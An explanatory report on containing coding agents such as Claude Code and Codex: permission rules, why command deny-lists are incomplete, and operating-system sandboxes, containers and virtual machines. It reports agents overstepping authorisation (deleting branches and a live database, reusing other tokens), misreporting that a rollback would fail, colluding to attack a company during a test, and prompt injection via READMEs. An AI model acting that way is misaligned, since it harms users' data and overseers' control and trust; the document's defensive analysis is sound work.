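# Containing coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex when they can use more than a fixed list of tools

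## What can a coding agent do on a computer, and what can go wrong?

A coding agent is a language model that works in a loop, reading files, running commands and editing code until it has finished a task. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are among the best known. Programmers run them in a terminal on their own machines, or on a rented machine in the cloud, to do tasks such as fixing a bug or moving a project to a newer version of a library. To do this work, the agent needs much the same access as the programmer. Containing it means limiting that access and checking how the agent uses it, so that a bad action does little harm.

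### The agent loop

A language model by itself only produces text. The harness, the ordinary software around the model, turns some of that text into action. In Anthropic's terms, Claude Code is the harness and Claude is the model inside it.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle in OpenAI's Codex. The harness first builds a prompt from the user's request, standing instructions, a note on the current folder and a list of available tools, then sends it to the model. If the model replies with a message for the user, the turn is over. Otherwise the reply contains a tool call, a structured request for the harness to do something, such as run a command in a given folder with a given time limit. The harness carries out the call, adds the output to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back to the model. A single user request can lead to hundreds of these rounds.

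The model has no direct access to the disk or the network, so a check in the harness can block a tool call before it runs. Once the harness has started a program, however, that program acts on its own, and the harness may receive only its printed output. All the information the model receives about the task is text in one growing prompt, whether it comes from the user, a file, a web page or an error message.

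A harness can be very small because the shell, the program that accepts typed commands, provides most of what an agent needs. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) compares the source code of eleven agents. The smallest, Mini-SWE-Agent, has about 100 lines of code, and the shell is its only tool. Its reported results on a standard test of repairing real software are in the same range as those of systems a thousand times its size.

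An assistant inside a code editor can do less than a coding agent. It sees the open file, suggests text and perhaps calls a few built-in functions such as search. A bad suggestion has no effect until the programmer accepts it. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, treat the move from suggestion to execution as the main source of the risks they study, because the model's errors reach code, configuration and servers before a person steps in.

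Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes the reach of an agent in a terminal: "If you can do it from the command line, Claude can too." That includes using the user's files and, unless something prevents it, the logins that the user's programs have saved on the machine. The agent can also use programs that did not exist when the task began. Fu, Wei and colleagues (2026) point out in *Code as Agent Harness* that agents write tests, scripts and temporary tools during a task, then run and revise them.

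### An ordinary task

Suppose a user asks an agent to update a dependency, fix the tests that break and open a pull request. A dependency is an outside library the project relies on. A pull request is a proposal to merge changes into the shared code, and colleagues can review the changes first.

The agent finds the library in the project's list of dependencies, raises the version number and installs the new release. It runs the tests, and some fail. It reads the errors, searches for the code that calls the library, perhaps looks up the release notes on the web, edits the code and runs the tests again. When they pass, it saves the changes on a new branch (a separate line of work in the repository), uploads the branch to a code host such as GitHub and opens the pull request.

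| | What the task needs | What the same access may also reach |
|---|---|---|
| Read | The dependency list, source code, tests, release notes | Other projects, saved passwords and keys |
| Write | The dependency list, source code, tests, a new branch | Any file that the user can change |
| Run | The package manager, the tests, git, short scripts of the agent's own | Any program on the machine, including code that arrives inside a downloaded package |
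| Contact | The package registry, the library's website, the code host | Any server that the user's machine can reach, company databases included |

Uploading the new branch also requires a login, because the code host accepts branches only from users with write access to the repository. The agent therefore uses the user's access token, which can often delete branches too.

### Where harm comes from

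Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* divides the risks into misuse by the user, misbehaviour by the model and attacks from outside. Misuse includes carelessness, such as telling the agent to skip an annoying check or to run a destructive command that the user does not understand. The user may also be tricked. In an internal exercise in February 2026, an employee gave Claude Code a prompt from a colleague who was playing the attacker, and Claude Code sent out credentials in 24 of 25 attempts. A defence that looks for departures from the user's wishes is unlikely to catch this, because the request came from the user.

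Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* divides misbehaviour by the model into narrower categories. One is overeager action, in which the agent takes a harmful step to help with the task, beyond what the user authorised. Anthropic keeps an internal log of such incidents. In one, an agent misread an instruction and deleted branches on the shared code host. In another, an agent uploaded an engineer's GitHub access token to an internal computing cluster. Agents also tried to run migrations, which change a database's structure, on a production database that serves live users. Anthropic attributes all of these to overeagerness, although the deleted branches could as easily count as a misunderstanding.

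Overeager steps are hard to spot because they look like competent problem-solving. In the dependency update, the code host might refuse the upload because the user's token lacks a permission. An overeager agent then searches the machine for another token and uses it. The pull request opens and the user is pleased, but nobody agreed to the agent using the second token, which may belong to a different job.

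Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, tried to measure how often coding agents do more than the user asked. An agent could complete each of their 500 harmless tasks without overstepping, but each contained a trap for an agent that went further. In one, the user asks the agent to tidy a folder that holds the only copy of a set of production passwords. Over about 7,500 runs, Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI overstepped in 5.4% to 27.7% of cases, depending on the product and the model inside it. OpenHands, whose harness stops to ask before continuing, did so in 0.2% to 4.5%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 alone ranged from 1.1% to 27.7%, depending on the harness. Claude Code never overstepped when the prompt spelled out what the user allowed, but did so in 17.1% of the matching tasks when that passage was missing. Because every task contains a trap, the comparison between harnesses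 is more useful than the percentages themselves, which don't show how often agents overstep in ordinary work.

Honest mistakes happen when the agent is wrong about its surroundings, such as when it takes a shared resource for a test copy or somebody else's branch for its own. TechRadar's *'I broke something'* reports a case that a developer described on Reddit. The developer had told a Claude Code agent to work on copies and leave the originals alone, but the test folder contained 614 links that looked like ordinary folders and pointed to the live files. While cleaning up the test folder, the agent followed the links and deleted 48,218 live files in under two minutes, along with the stored history that could have restored them. This is one user's account, and the post has since disappeared, but none of the steps it describes is unusual.

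In a prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in content that the agent reads, aiming to turn it away from the user's task. This is possible because the harness appends each tool's output to the same prompt that carries the user's request, and the model has to work out from the text which parts to obey. Bolin describes labels that tell the model how much weight to give each part of the prompt, but they can't guarantee that it will ignore planted instructions. In the dependency update, the attacker could plant text in the library's release notes or its README, the introductory file that most projects carry. Anthropic points out that a connector to GitHub can pass every malware check and still load a README with malicious instructions into the prompt.

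Finally, a model might pursue an aim of its own. Anthropic writes that it does not currently see this in practice, though it tests every model for it before release. Even so, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a list by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous behaviour, includes 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. Of these, 25 involve both overreach and deception. According to METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026), agents routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to complete hard tasks or appear to have completed them.

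The most widely covered case dates from July 2026. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) summarises what investigators found. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of tens of thousands of agents in isolated environments. Some agents with an impossible task found a way to exchange messages with agents elsewhere in the test, and about 700 agents joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face without any person directing them to. The agents were still trying to get through the evaluation, so whether they had a goal of their own depends partly on how the term is defined. But an agent that will work around any obstacle to finish its task, and may misreport what it did, needs much the same limits as one with a goal of its own.

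### Which of these happen most

Wang and colleagues also catalogued 199 incidents, first reported between January 2025 and October 2026, in which an agent's own action caused harm or served an attacker. Coding agents were involved in 67 of them. Somebody suffered real harm in 72 of the 199 incidents. No attacker was present in 62 of those 72, and only 2 were prompt injections. The most common causes were an action on the wrong target (23 cases) and a high-impact action with no person or limit to check it (21). By contrast, 76 of the 89 attacks that researchers demonstrated on shipped products were prompt injections.

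Prompt injection may do more harm than known incidents suggest, because people notice a missing database at once but may never discover a stolen key. Anthropic observes that after a successful injection, the log shows only a successful and authorised request. Undetected attacks are probably not the only reason prompt injection appears to do little harm. Wang and colleagues recreated incidents and tested five current models on them, and every model did less harm in the recreated prompt injections than in the incidents without an attacker. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did no harm in 138 runs with planted instructions or similar untrusted text, but did harm in 26% of runs with no attacker. However, the recreated attacks use a fixed text, and a real attacker can keep trying. Anthropic reports that on an outside benchmark, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt and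 5% to 6% of the time after 100 attempts that adapted to the model's responses.

User complaints suggest that safety failures also happen during ordinary work. Al Hasan and Biswas went through 16,586 GitHub issues about AI coding tools and confirmed 547 safety failures, 326 of which they rated high or critical. Destructive operations were involved in 134, and in 100 the agent got around an access limit. More than 65% of the failures arose during bug fixing or setup and configuration, which are roughly the tasks involved in a dependency update. These counts don't give a failure rate, because users file issues only about sessions that went badly.

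### The Replit deletion

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was trying out a coding agent from Replit, a company that hosts software projects. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent deleted a live database during a code freeze, when nobody may change the production system. Lemkin had told the agent not to proceed without human approval. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. The agent then wrongly told Lemkin that a rollback would not work, and he recovered the data by hand. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and announced automatic separation of development and production databases, better rollback and a mode in which the agent can only plan.

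Wang and colleagues rebuilt the incident to test whether it happened because development work shared a database with the live site. In their version, the user reports a broken search function. The project's tests recreate a table in the production database, so an agent that runs them to check its repair wipes 1,206 records. The control is identical except that the tests use a temporary database. Current models wiped the records in about half of the runs with the shared database and in none of the 15 control runs. An agent doing the dependency update would normally run the tests too.

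The shipped products, Codex CLI and Claude Code, did better on this incident. Both ran unattended under the code freeze, and in each of their three runs they asked for permission and deleted nothing. Across ten rebuilt incidents of destructive action, each product caused harm in 3 of 30 runs. All of the harm came from one incident, in which the agent copied empty placeholders for files stored in iCloud and then deleted the originals. Neither product detected the danger in any of its three runs of that incident. Three runs per incident is a small sample.

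### Likelihood and blast radius

*The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of 487 records that includes the Replit deletion, treats such events as failures of a whole system, involving the model's behaviour together with credentials, tools, untrusted content and delegated authority. The matched control supports this view, since the harm vanished when the live data was out of reach, even though the models and the task stayed the same. Wang and colleagues found that, across all 108 of their rebuilds, differences between the incidents explained 75% of the variation in how often harm occurred, while differences between the five models explained only 2%.

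This is why Anthropic splits risk into the likelihood of a failure and the blast radius, which is the most damage an agent could do with its access. Better training and safeguards have made failures less likely, but the blast radius has grown because people give more capable agents more access. Anthropic writes that a year earlier it would have refused to give Claude enough access to take down an internal service, and that such access is now routine there.

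Because agents act so often, the severity of a failure matters even when its likelihood is low. If one action in 10,000 goes badly wrong, a company whose agents take 10,000 actions a day should expect about one such failure daily. The company can tolerate that if the worst result is a spoiled branch that a colleague can throw away, but not if the agent's test configuration contains the password to the customer database.

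Anthropic names three places to put defences. One is the environment in which the agent runs. In a sandbox, for instance, the operating system or a virtual machine limits which files and servers a program can reach. These limits apply whatever the cause of a bad action. A password that never enters the sandbox cannot leak from it, whether the user was careless, the model did more than it was asked, or the README contained malicious instructions.

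Defenders can also work on the model, by training it, instructing it and using classifiers to check its behaviour. These checks include a model reviewer that allows or refuses actions in a person's place. Such defences change what an agent tends to do but not what it is able to do. The remaining defences apply to the outside content an agent reads and the tools that fetch it. A defender can inspect a tool's output before the model sees it, or limit what the tool can do. An agent with read-only access to a database may still read a planted instruction there, but it cannot use that connection to delete the records.

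## Why is a fixed list of approved tools not enough?

The simplest way to limit an agent is to list what it may do. Claude Code and Codex both let users do this with permission rules, which allow a kind of tool call, deny it, or require the user's approval. The harness enforces these rules, so they limit the model even when it doesn't follow instructions. According to Anthropic, a prompt shapes what Claude tries to do but doesn't change what Claude Code allows.

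A fixed list of approved tools is a good description of what an agent can do as long as each tool performs one kind of action, but a tool that runs shell commands can do almost anything.

### How the rules work

A Claude Code rule consists of a tool's name, usually followed by a pattern in parentheses. The tool that runs shell commands is called `Bash`, so `Bash(npm test)` matches one exact command, which runs a JavaScript project's tests through the package manager npm. An asterisk stands for any text, so `Bash(npm test *)` also matches the command with options after it. Users don't have to write this rule themselves, because when Claude Code asks for permission to run the tests, they can answer "Yes, and don't ask again for: npm test *". This saves the rule for all later sessions in the repository, whatever the task.

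Claude Code checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and applies the first one that matches. Specific rules get no priority over general ones. If a user denies `Bash(aws *)`, which covers every use of Amazon's cloud command, an allow rule for one harmless `aws` command has no effect. A company can also set central deny rules that its users' own settings can't override. But on personal machines without central settings or a company login, an installed mod (an add-on that runs inside Claude Code) can approve a call that a deny rule refuses (Soldani, 2026, *Claude Code Complete User Handbook*).

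A rule that lets Claude Code run the tests does not cover a longer command that runs the tests and then deletes a folder. Claude Code splits the longer command into its parts and requires permission for each one. A deny rule that matches any part blocks the whole command.

Codex has a similar system, which OpenAI's *Rules* labels experimental. A Codex rule gives the opening words of a command, such as `gh pr view` for displaying a pull request, and a decision: allow, prompt or forbidden. If several rules match, Codex applies the strictest decision. Codex also splits simple compound commands, but it applies the rules to a script as a single unit if the script uses more advanced shell features.

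In Claude Code, an "allow" rule lets a command run without a prompt. In Codex, it also lets the command run outside the sandbox, so a careless rule removes two protections.

Most of what an agent does will not be on any list, so a lot depends on what happens when no rule matches. In Claude Code, the permission mode determines this. According to Soldani's handbook, which was checked against the documentation in November 2026, Manual mode asks the user about most actions, Don't Ask mode refuses any action that would need a prompt, and auto mode hands the decision to a model reviewer. Auto mode is now the built-in starting mode for interactive terminal sessions on every plan. Bypass mode skips ordinary prompts. By default, Codex runs commands inside the sandbox without asking, and asks when a command needs to edit files outside the workspace or use the network, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals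 & security*. A stricter setting automatically runs only reads that Codex recognises as safe.

### Permission to run the tests

In the dependency update from the previous section, allowing `npm test` lets the agent run whatever code the test files contain, including code it writes itself. npm runs whatever command the project has defined as its test command. The test files are ordinary programs that can open files, start other programs and contact servers, and the agent has to edit them because repairing the failing tests is part of its task.

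An approved command can do damage even without a hostile agent or an attacker. In the reconstruction of the Replit incident, the command that wiped the production records was the one that ran the project's tests, so a rule that allowed the tests would also have allowed the deletion.

A fixed list is not enough because the rules apply to the text of a command, not to what the program does once it is running. Anthropic acknowledges that a rule against reading a file applies to Claude's built-in file tools and to shell commands that Claude Code recognises as reading files, but not to a Python or Node script that opens the file itself. So even if a user denies Claude access to a file of passwords, the test suite can still read it.

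*The Compiler May Read It, the Agent May Not* (2026) describes a version of the same problem in which an agent has to work on a research program without seeing part of its source code. The agent must be able to run the compiler, which has to read the hidden part to turn the source code into a program that can run. Rules that match commands and file paths can miss what an allowed compiler or build step does with the hidden code.

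Interpreters, the programs that run scripts in languages such as Python, make the list even less informative. The single entry `Bash(python *)` covers every program that the agent can write in Python, including programs that run shell commands. An entry for a package manager is almost as broad, because a package manager can run code that comes with a package. Entries for launchers, which start other programs inside a prepared development environment, are also broad. Anthropic advises users to write a separate rule for each command that a launcher may start, naming both the launcher and the command.

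Many users have written broad allow rules. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had manually created an allow rule for Bash. 5% allowed any shell command outright, and another 43% had interpreter rules, which Anthropic considers essentially equivalent in practice. The share was growing by roughly 5 percentage points every five weeks. It is somewhat unclear whether the 5% and 43% refer to all active users, in which case nearly everyone who wrote a rule wrote a very broad one, or only to users with a rule, in which case about half of them did. Either way, the list no longer limited much for a large group of users.

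An agent writes many short scripts, each slightly different, so a narrow rule that approves one will rarely match the next. The user then has to keep answering permission prompts or widen the rule to `python *`.

In auto mode, Anthropic's Claude Code suspends allow rules that are too broad, such as one for Python, because they would let commands skip the model reviewer. The rules apply again when the user switches to another mode. However, Claude Code needs a list of its own to recognise which allow rules are too broad.

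### Lists of forbidden commands

If a user instead allows the shell in general and forbids dangerous commands, the agent may still be able to get the same result with a different command. Operating systems come with hundreds of small programs whose abilities overlap, and programmers install more. A deny rule blocks a particular way of writing a command, but the user usually wants to prevent the result.

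Chen and Lin (2026), in *One Goal, Many Commands*, measured how often this goes wrong. They collected 1,709 lists of forbidden commands, with 13,332 rules in total, from public GitHub projects: 1,000 for Claude Code, 136 for Codex and 573 for the open-source agent OpenCode. They looked at seven file operations: reading, writing, creating, deleting, copying, changing permissions and changing the owner. If a list blocked at least one command for one of these operations, they assumed that its author wanted to prevent that operation and searched for other commands that would achieve it.

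To find them, Chen and Lin gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the documentation for the programs in a standard Linux installation and had it propose commands. They ran each command in a sandbox and checked what happened to a marked test file. If a command failed, the model got the error message and up to five attempts to fix the command. They counted only commands that worked in the sandbox, so the result doesn't depend on the model's prediction of what a command would do. The evaluation took three hours and cost $25.

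Between 69.0% and 98.6% of the lists were incomplete, depending on the operation. Projects with many GitHub stars sometimes had more complete lists, but for every operation, at least 44% of the lists in every group of projects were incomplete. Chen and Lin also found that Claude Code's own list of programs that can run arbitrary code was incomplete, and they reported this to Anthropic. Auto mode uses that list to decide which broad allow rules to set aside.

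The data supported two of three explanations for why programs are missing from the lists. The first is that list authors don't know the less common programs, and rarely used programs were more likely to be missing. The second is that authors leave versatile programs off the list because they need them for harmless work. Programs that could perform several of the seven operations slipped past a median of 664 lists, compared with 281 for programs that could perform only one. The data did not support the third explanation, that the missing programs have hidden abilities, because most of the gaps involved programs whose short user guides mention the operation.

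Adding the missing commands to the list is a poor fix. A list would need 217 more commands on average to close the gaps for reading files alone. The average was 54 for deletion and only 3 for changing a file's permissions, so a few narrow operations are manageable. But a longer list also blocks more programs that are useful to the agent.

Chen and Lin's percentages may overstate the problem in one way. Someone who forbids one notorious deletion command may only want to prevent a common accident, but Chen and Lin would still count the list as incomplete if another command could delete a file. The percentages understate the problem in other ways, since the model will have missed some commands and the study leaves out the network entirely. Chen and Lin also assume an attacker who can choose the agent's commands. An agent that makes an honest mistake will more often use the usual command, which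 a deny rule catches.

An overeager agent may look for another way to do what a rule has blocked. Anthropic says a deny or ask rule for Bash covers the form of a command that Claude usually produces and "isn't a security boundary around the program".

### What lists do well

Lists work much better when the tool call describes the whole action. For example, Claude Code's WebFetch tool takes a web address and retrieves the page. A rule can name the permitted website, and Claude Code compares it with the hostname in the request. Anthropic warns that the same restriction is fragile when written for a general download command in the shell, because the same address can appear in the command in several forms. The WebFetch rule governs only that tool. If shell commands can use the network, a list of allowed domains has to apply to them too, and it has to be enforced by something other than matching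 the command's text.

Tools from an MCP server (a program that offers tools to an agent through a common standard) can be equally narrow. A user can allow a tool that reads a pull request but not the one that merges it. This restriction depends on the tool doing what its name suggests, but at least the agent can't use a request for a pull request to run a program it wrote.

Rules are also predictable, because the same command under the same rules gets the same decision. A model reviewer or a tired person might not be as consistent. A team can keep the rules in its repository, review changes to them and check later why a command ran. Codex also lets rule writers attach examples of commands that should and should not match. It checks the examples when it loads the rules, and a separate command shows which decision a proposed command would get. These features catch mistakes in the rules, but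 they can't show what an allowed program will do.

Allow rules also reduce interruptions. *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how the company's engineers can have Codex view pull requests or inspect the state of a computing cluster without an approval prompt, because the rules allow specific read-only commands for those jobs. Administrators separately require Codex to run in a sandboxed mode, so the rules are narrow exceptions to an existing limit. This is much safer than making `python *` the main permission on an unprotected laptop.

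Ask rules remain useful for actions with consequences outside the workspace. In the dependency update, a user could allow the tests and require a prompt for `git push`, the command that uploads the branch. Claude Code still shows that prompt even when it lets other sandboxed commands run without asking. The rule may miss an unusual form of the command, but it gives the user a chance to review the changes before an ordinary upload.

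### Rules alone or rules with a sandbox

Coding agents differ considerably in what enforces their rules. Barbaste and colleagues compared the enforcement mechanisms in the source code of the eleven harnesses they studied, as of July 2026. Some can run commands in a container, a separate environment with its own view of files and processes, instead of using an operating-system sandbox directly.

| Isolation | Harnesses | Arrangement |
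|---|---|---|
| Operating-system sandbox | Codex, Gemini CLI, Claude Code | Codex and Gemini CLI support Linux, macOS and Windows; Claude Code's sandbox is optional |
| Choice of execution environment | OpenHands, Mini-SWE-Agent, Hermes | Options include containers; Hermes has no isolation when it runs commands locally |
| None built in | Mistral Vibe, OpenCode, Pi, Aider, OpenClaw | Safety rests on rules, prompts or the user's own precautions; Pi supports sandboxes as extensions |

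OpenCode shows how much a harness can do with rules alone. It parses each shell command, works out which paths a file command would touch, and asks the user before the agent reaches outside the project. If the user chooses "always allow", OpenCode limits the permission to one kind of command, such as `git commit`, instead of allowing every use of git. But these rules can't restrict what a test suite does once it is running, and OpenCode allows most actions inside the project by default.

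Hermes uses command checks partly as a substitute for isolation. When it runs commands directly on the user's machine, it checks for dangerous patterns and blocks a short list of catastrophic commands even if the user has turned approvals off. In a container, it normally skips the checks for dangerous commands.

Pi has no built-in command permissions or sandbox. Its developers argue that a partial sandbox inside the program "would be easy to misunderstand as a security boundary". This warning is fair, and it applies at least as well to a long list of forbidden commands. It's a weaker argument against a sandbox that the operating system enforces, and Pi's users still need to isolate the agent some other way.

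Barbaste and colleagues describe how the harnesses work but don't measure how often each one prevents harm. Li (2026) provides some direct evidence in *ParseGap*. Li found that the command checkers of all eight agents tested, which did not include Claude Code, allowed some commands with forbidden effects. Codex's read-only sandbox, tested without allow rules, let through no lasting file changes in 83 cases.

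Permission rules are still needed alongside a sandbox. Claude Code's sandbox applies to shell commands and the programs they start, while permission rules govern its built-in file tools. A settings file in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) uses both in a real research project. It allows every shell command, denies three download commands and Claude Code's web tools, forbids the file tools from reading folders that hold keys, and turns the sandbox on. The accompanying guide says the configuration blocks all web access. Denying three download commands can't do that while every other program remains available, so any reliable limit on network access has to come from the sandbox.

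## How does a sandbox limit an agent's commands?

A permission rule can allow or block `npm test`, but it can't limit what the tests do once they are running. A sandbox can, because every program has to go through the operating system to open a file or contact a server. The operating system normally gives a program the same access as the user who started it, but it gives a sandboxed program less. If a file is protected, the operating system blocks changes to it whether they come from a test suite, a Python script or an obscure system tool, so nobody has to think of every command that might change it.

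### One command, step by step

Suppose Codex is working on the dependency update and the model generates the command `npm test`. The harness first determines which limits apply. *Inside the Codex Sandbox* (Vaughan, 2026) describes how every Codex command passes through the same code, with a policy that specifies which folders the command may write to and whether it may use the network. By default, the tests can read most of the disk and write to the workspace and temporary folders, but they can't use the network.

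The harness then has the operating system start npm under this policy. npm starts Node, the program that runs JavaScript, and Node may start more programs to run several tests at once. The OpenAI engineer Wiesen explains in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* that the limits pass down to every program that the first one starts. The tests therefore can't gain access by launching another program.

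If a test now tries to save a settings file in the user's home folder, outside the workspace, the operating system blocks the write. The test gets an ordinary error such as "Operation not permitted", and the harness adds it to the prompt like any other output. The model can then change the test to write to the workspace, or request to run the command again without the sandbox.

In Codex, the user or a model reviewer normally decides on a request to run a command outside the sandbox. In Claude Code, what happens depends on the permission mode, as with other commands that no rule covers. However, Anthropic notes that an allow rule for a command also approves a second attempt outside the sandbox. A user who saved a rule for `npm test *` has therefore also agreed, probably without realising it, to let Claude retry the tests with full access. Users can turn off these retries.

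The sandbox also restricts other steps in the dependency update. Installing the new release requires the network, so Codex has to ask for permission, and Claude Code asks the first time a command contacts the package registry. Saving the changes on a new branch means writing to `.git`, the folder where git keeps a project's history. Codex makes that folder read-only, so it has to ask again. Claude Code protects only the parts of `.git` that can make git run other programs, so an ordinary commit goes through.

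Some tools don't work in a sandbox. On a Mac, GitHub's command-line program may fail inside Claude Code's sandbox because it can't verify the server's certificate. One of Anthropic's suggested fixes is to exempt the program from the sandbox, but it then runs with the user's full access and saved logins. A user who wants the agent to open a pull request will probably accept that, but each exemption makes the sandbox less useful.

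### How macOS, Linux and Windows enforce the limits

macOS has a built-in sandboxing framework called Seatbelt. The harness writes a profile, a text file that sets out what the program may do, and macOS checks each attempt to open a file or make a connection against it. Codex's profile denies everything by default and then adds the permitted actions. Seatbelt checks where a file really is, so a link in the workspace doesn't give access to the folder it points to. Claude Code's profile also blocks Apple Events, the messages that one Mac program uses to control another. Without that block, a sandboxed command could have another application do something outside the sandbox.

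On Linux, the harness combines several features of the kernel, the core of the operating system that controls files, memory and devices:

- Namespaces give a program its own view of part of the computer. A small tool called bubblewrap sets them up and then starts the command inside. The command may see the whole disk as read-only except for the workspace, and a network with no connection to the outside. In Codex, it also can't see the other programs that are running.
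- seccomp filters system calls, the requests that programs make to the kernel. Claude Code has an optional seccomp filter that blocks Unix sockets, the channels that programs on the same computer use to communicate. Some of those programs, such as the container software Docker, have so much access that a command able to control them can effectively control the computer.
- Landlock lets a program give up access to files, for itself and for any program it starts. Barbaste and colleagues found that Codex now ships its own copy of bubblewrap and keeps Landlock only as a fallback.

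Sandboxing Codex was harder on Windows. When Wiesen joined the Codex team in September 2025, Codex had no Windows sandbox, so users had to either approve nearly every command or give Codex full access. Wiesen's team considered three existing Windows features. AppContainer is designed for applications whose needs are known in advance, and a coding agent's aren't. Windows Sandbox, a disposable virtual machine, would have separated Codex from the user's real project and tools, and Home editions of Windows don't include it. The third feature would have let the team mark the workspace as less trusted, but then any other less trusted program on the computer could have written to it.

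The Codex team built its own sandbox for Windows. Windows gives each running program a token, which records its identity and rights. Codex uses a restricted token, so Windows allows a write only if both the user and a special identity that exists only for the sandbox have permission to change the file. Codex gives this identity write access to the workspace but not to `.git` or the folders that hold Codex's own settings.

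Codex first tried to limit network access by changing settings so that git, package installers and other common tools would send their traffic to a dead address. A program that ignored those settings could still connect, which Wiesen considered too risky. Windows Firewall can block a program's traffic reliably, but it couldn't single out commands running under the restricted token. So Codex now creates a separate Windows user, runs the commands as that user and has the firewall block that user's outgoing traffic. Someone with administrator rights has to approve this setup. Codex still has a version that works without those rights, but its network protection is weaker.

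### Containers and virtual machines

An operating-system sandbox restricts a command on the user's computer. A container instead gives the command a separate set of files, usually from a prepared image that includes the tools a project needs. On Linux, containers use namespaces, as bubblewrap does, and share the kernel with the rest of the computer. A serious kernel flaw could let a program escape from either a container or an operating-system sandbox.

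gVisor makes containers stronger by placing a second kernel, which is itself an ordinary program, between the container and the real one. The contained program sends its system calls to gVisor, which handles most of them, so the program has far less contact with the real kernel. Some programs run more slowly or don't work with it. When Claude runs code in the claude.ai chat service, it does so in a gVisor container on Anthropic's servers. The container has its own temporary files for each session and no access to the user's computer, so there is little it can damage, but it also can't work on a project stored there.

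A virtual machine has its own kernel and behaves like a separate computer. A program called a hypervisor isolates it from the host, the real computer it runs on. Anthropic considers a dedicated virtual machine the strongest separation available for Claude Code. It is also the slowest to start, because a whole operating system has to boot. A container also takes time to start, but an operating-system sandbox adds very little delay to each command.

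OpenAI chose operating-system sandboxes for local Codex mainly so that the agent can use the developer's real tools. OpenAI's *Inside the Codex sandbox* points out that many developers have customised their laptops. Recreating that setup in a container takes work, and some tasks depend on programs that only run on the host. In the dependency update, the tests should run with the developer's version of Node and system libraries, or they may pass for the agent and fail for the developer. In the cloud, there is no such setup, and OpenAI runs Codex in isolated containers.

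Anthropic chose a virtual machine for Claude Cowork, its desktop agent for general office work. Developers can often judge whether a shell command is safe, but most office workers can't, so Anthropic wanted a boundary that doesn't depend on the user's approval. The virtual machine can access only the folder the user selected and a folder of Claude settings. The user's passwords stay in the host's password store. Users can share a folder as read-only, writable, or writable without permission to delete.

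At first, the whole agent, including the agent loop, ran inside the virtual machine. This had a security advantage because no part of the agent outside the machine could grant exceptions. In Claude Code, by contrast, a process outside the sandbox decides whether the sandbox's limits apply to each command, and a planted instruction or a careless approval can lead it to run a command without them.

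When Cowork's agent loop ran inside the virtual machine, Cowork couldn't respond to the user if the virtual machine failed to start. Anthropic moved the loop to the host and left only code execution inside, so Claude can now help the user fix a broken virtual machine. Anthropic argues that the change had little effect on security, since the virtual machine still controls which files and servers the agent's code can reach. That is reasonable for shell commands and scripts, but any bug in the loop now affects software running on the user's own computer.

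Local MCP servers also moved out of the virtual machine. They were hard to audit there and tended to break when it updated, and some had to communicate with programs on the host, such as databases. They now run like any other software the user installs, so the virtual machine doesn't limit them. An organisation's administrators decide which ones to allow. The virtual machine also prevents security software on the host from monitoring what happens inside it, which some companies find hard to accept.

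The strength of a sandbox's isolation matters less than one might expect. Anthropic reports that the hypervisor, gVisor and seccomp have been dependable, and that its failures came from components it had written itself. In the deleted-database incidents from the first section, the agent did not need to break out of anything. If a virtual machine contains the password to a production database, it does not protect that database from a test suite that uses the password.

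### What the default settings allow

OpenAI's *Permissions* describes three built-in permission profiles for Codex. By default, Codex behaves much as it does under the `:workspace` profile. Claude Code's sandbox is off until the user or an administrator turns it on, while Cowork always uses its virtual machine.

| Setting | User's files that commands can read | User's files that commands can change | Network |
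|---|---|---|---|
| Codex `:read-only` | Most of the disk | None | Off |
| Codex `:workspace` | Most of the disk | The workspace and temporary folders, except `.git`, `.codex` and similar folders | Off |
| Codex `:danger-full-access` | Everything the user can read | Everything the user can change | Open |
| Claude Code's sandbox, once turned on | Most of the disk | The workspace and a temporary folder, except settings and similar files | Approved domains only, and the list starts empty |
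| Claude Cowork's virtual machine | The folders shared with it | The same folders, unless shared as read-only | Approved domains only |

Codex and Claude Code give commands broad read access to the disk, which often contains passwords and keys. OpenAI says compilers and build tools need libraries and configuration files from outside the repository, so limiting reads to the workspace would break many ordinary tasks. It acknowledges that files containing keys may remain readable. The sandbox relies on the network block to prevent a command from sending those files out, but the block doesn't stop a key from reaching the model's provider, because anything the agent reads becomes part of the prompt.

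Users can choose stricter limits. A custom Codex profile can deny access to the whole disk except the workspace and a minimal set of system folders that common tools need. Claude Code has a similar setting that blocks commands from reading the user's files outside the working folders. Either setting could make the tests fail until the user finds out which other files the tests need.

Codex protects `.git` and `.codex` because changes to them could give an agent more access. The `.codex` folder contains Codex's settings, so an agent that could edit it might be able to loosen its own limits. The `.git` folder can contain hooks, which are scripts that git runs automatically at moments such as before a commit. If the agent changed a hook, the user's next commit outside the sandbox would run the agent's code with the user's full access.

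Claude Code protects a longer list for the same reason, including its own settings, the file that lists a project's MCP servers, the settings folders of two popular code editors and the scripts that run when a shell starts. To exempt any path from this protection, users must turn off all of the sandbox's file limits.

Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) argues that a sandbox needs limits on both files and the network. With open network access, an agent could send out the user's private keys. With open file access, it could change the system in a way that later gives it network access. Removing either limit therefore weakens the other, and the `:danger-full-access` profile, which allows both kinds of access, is especially risky.

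### What the sandbox does not cover

Claude Code's sandbox restricts the commands Claude runs, while permission rules control the built-in file and web tools. MCP servers also run outside the sandbox with the user's full access, as do hooks that a user has set up for Claude Code itself. If a user blocks a password file in the sandbox settings, tests that Claude runs in the sandbox can't read it, but Claude's file tool still can. A permission rule that denies reading the file blocks both, because Claude Code also applies those rules to the sandbox.

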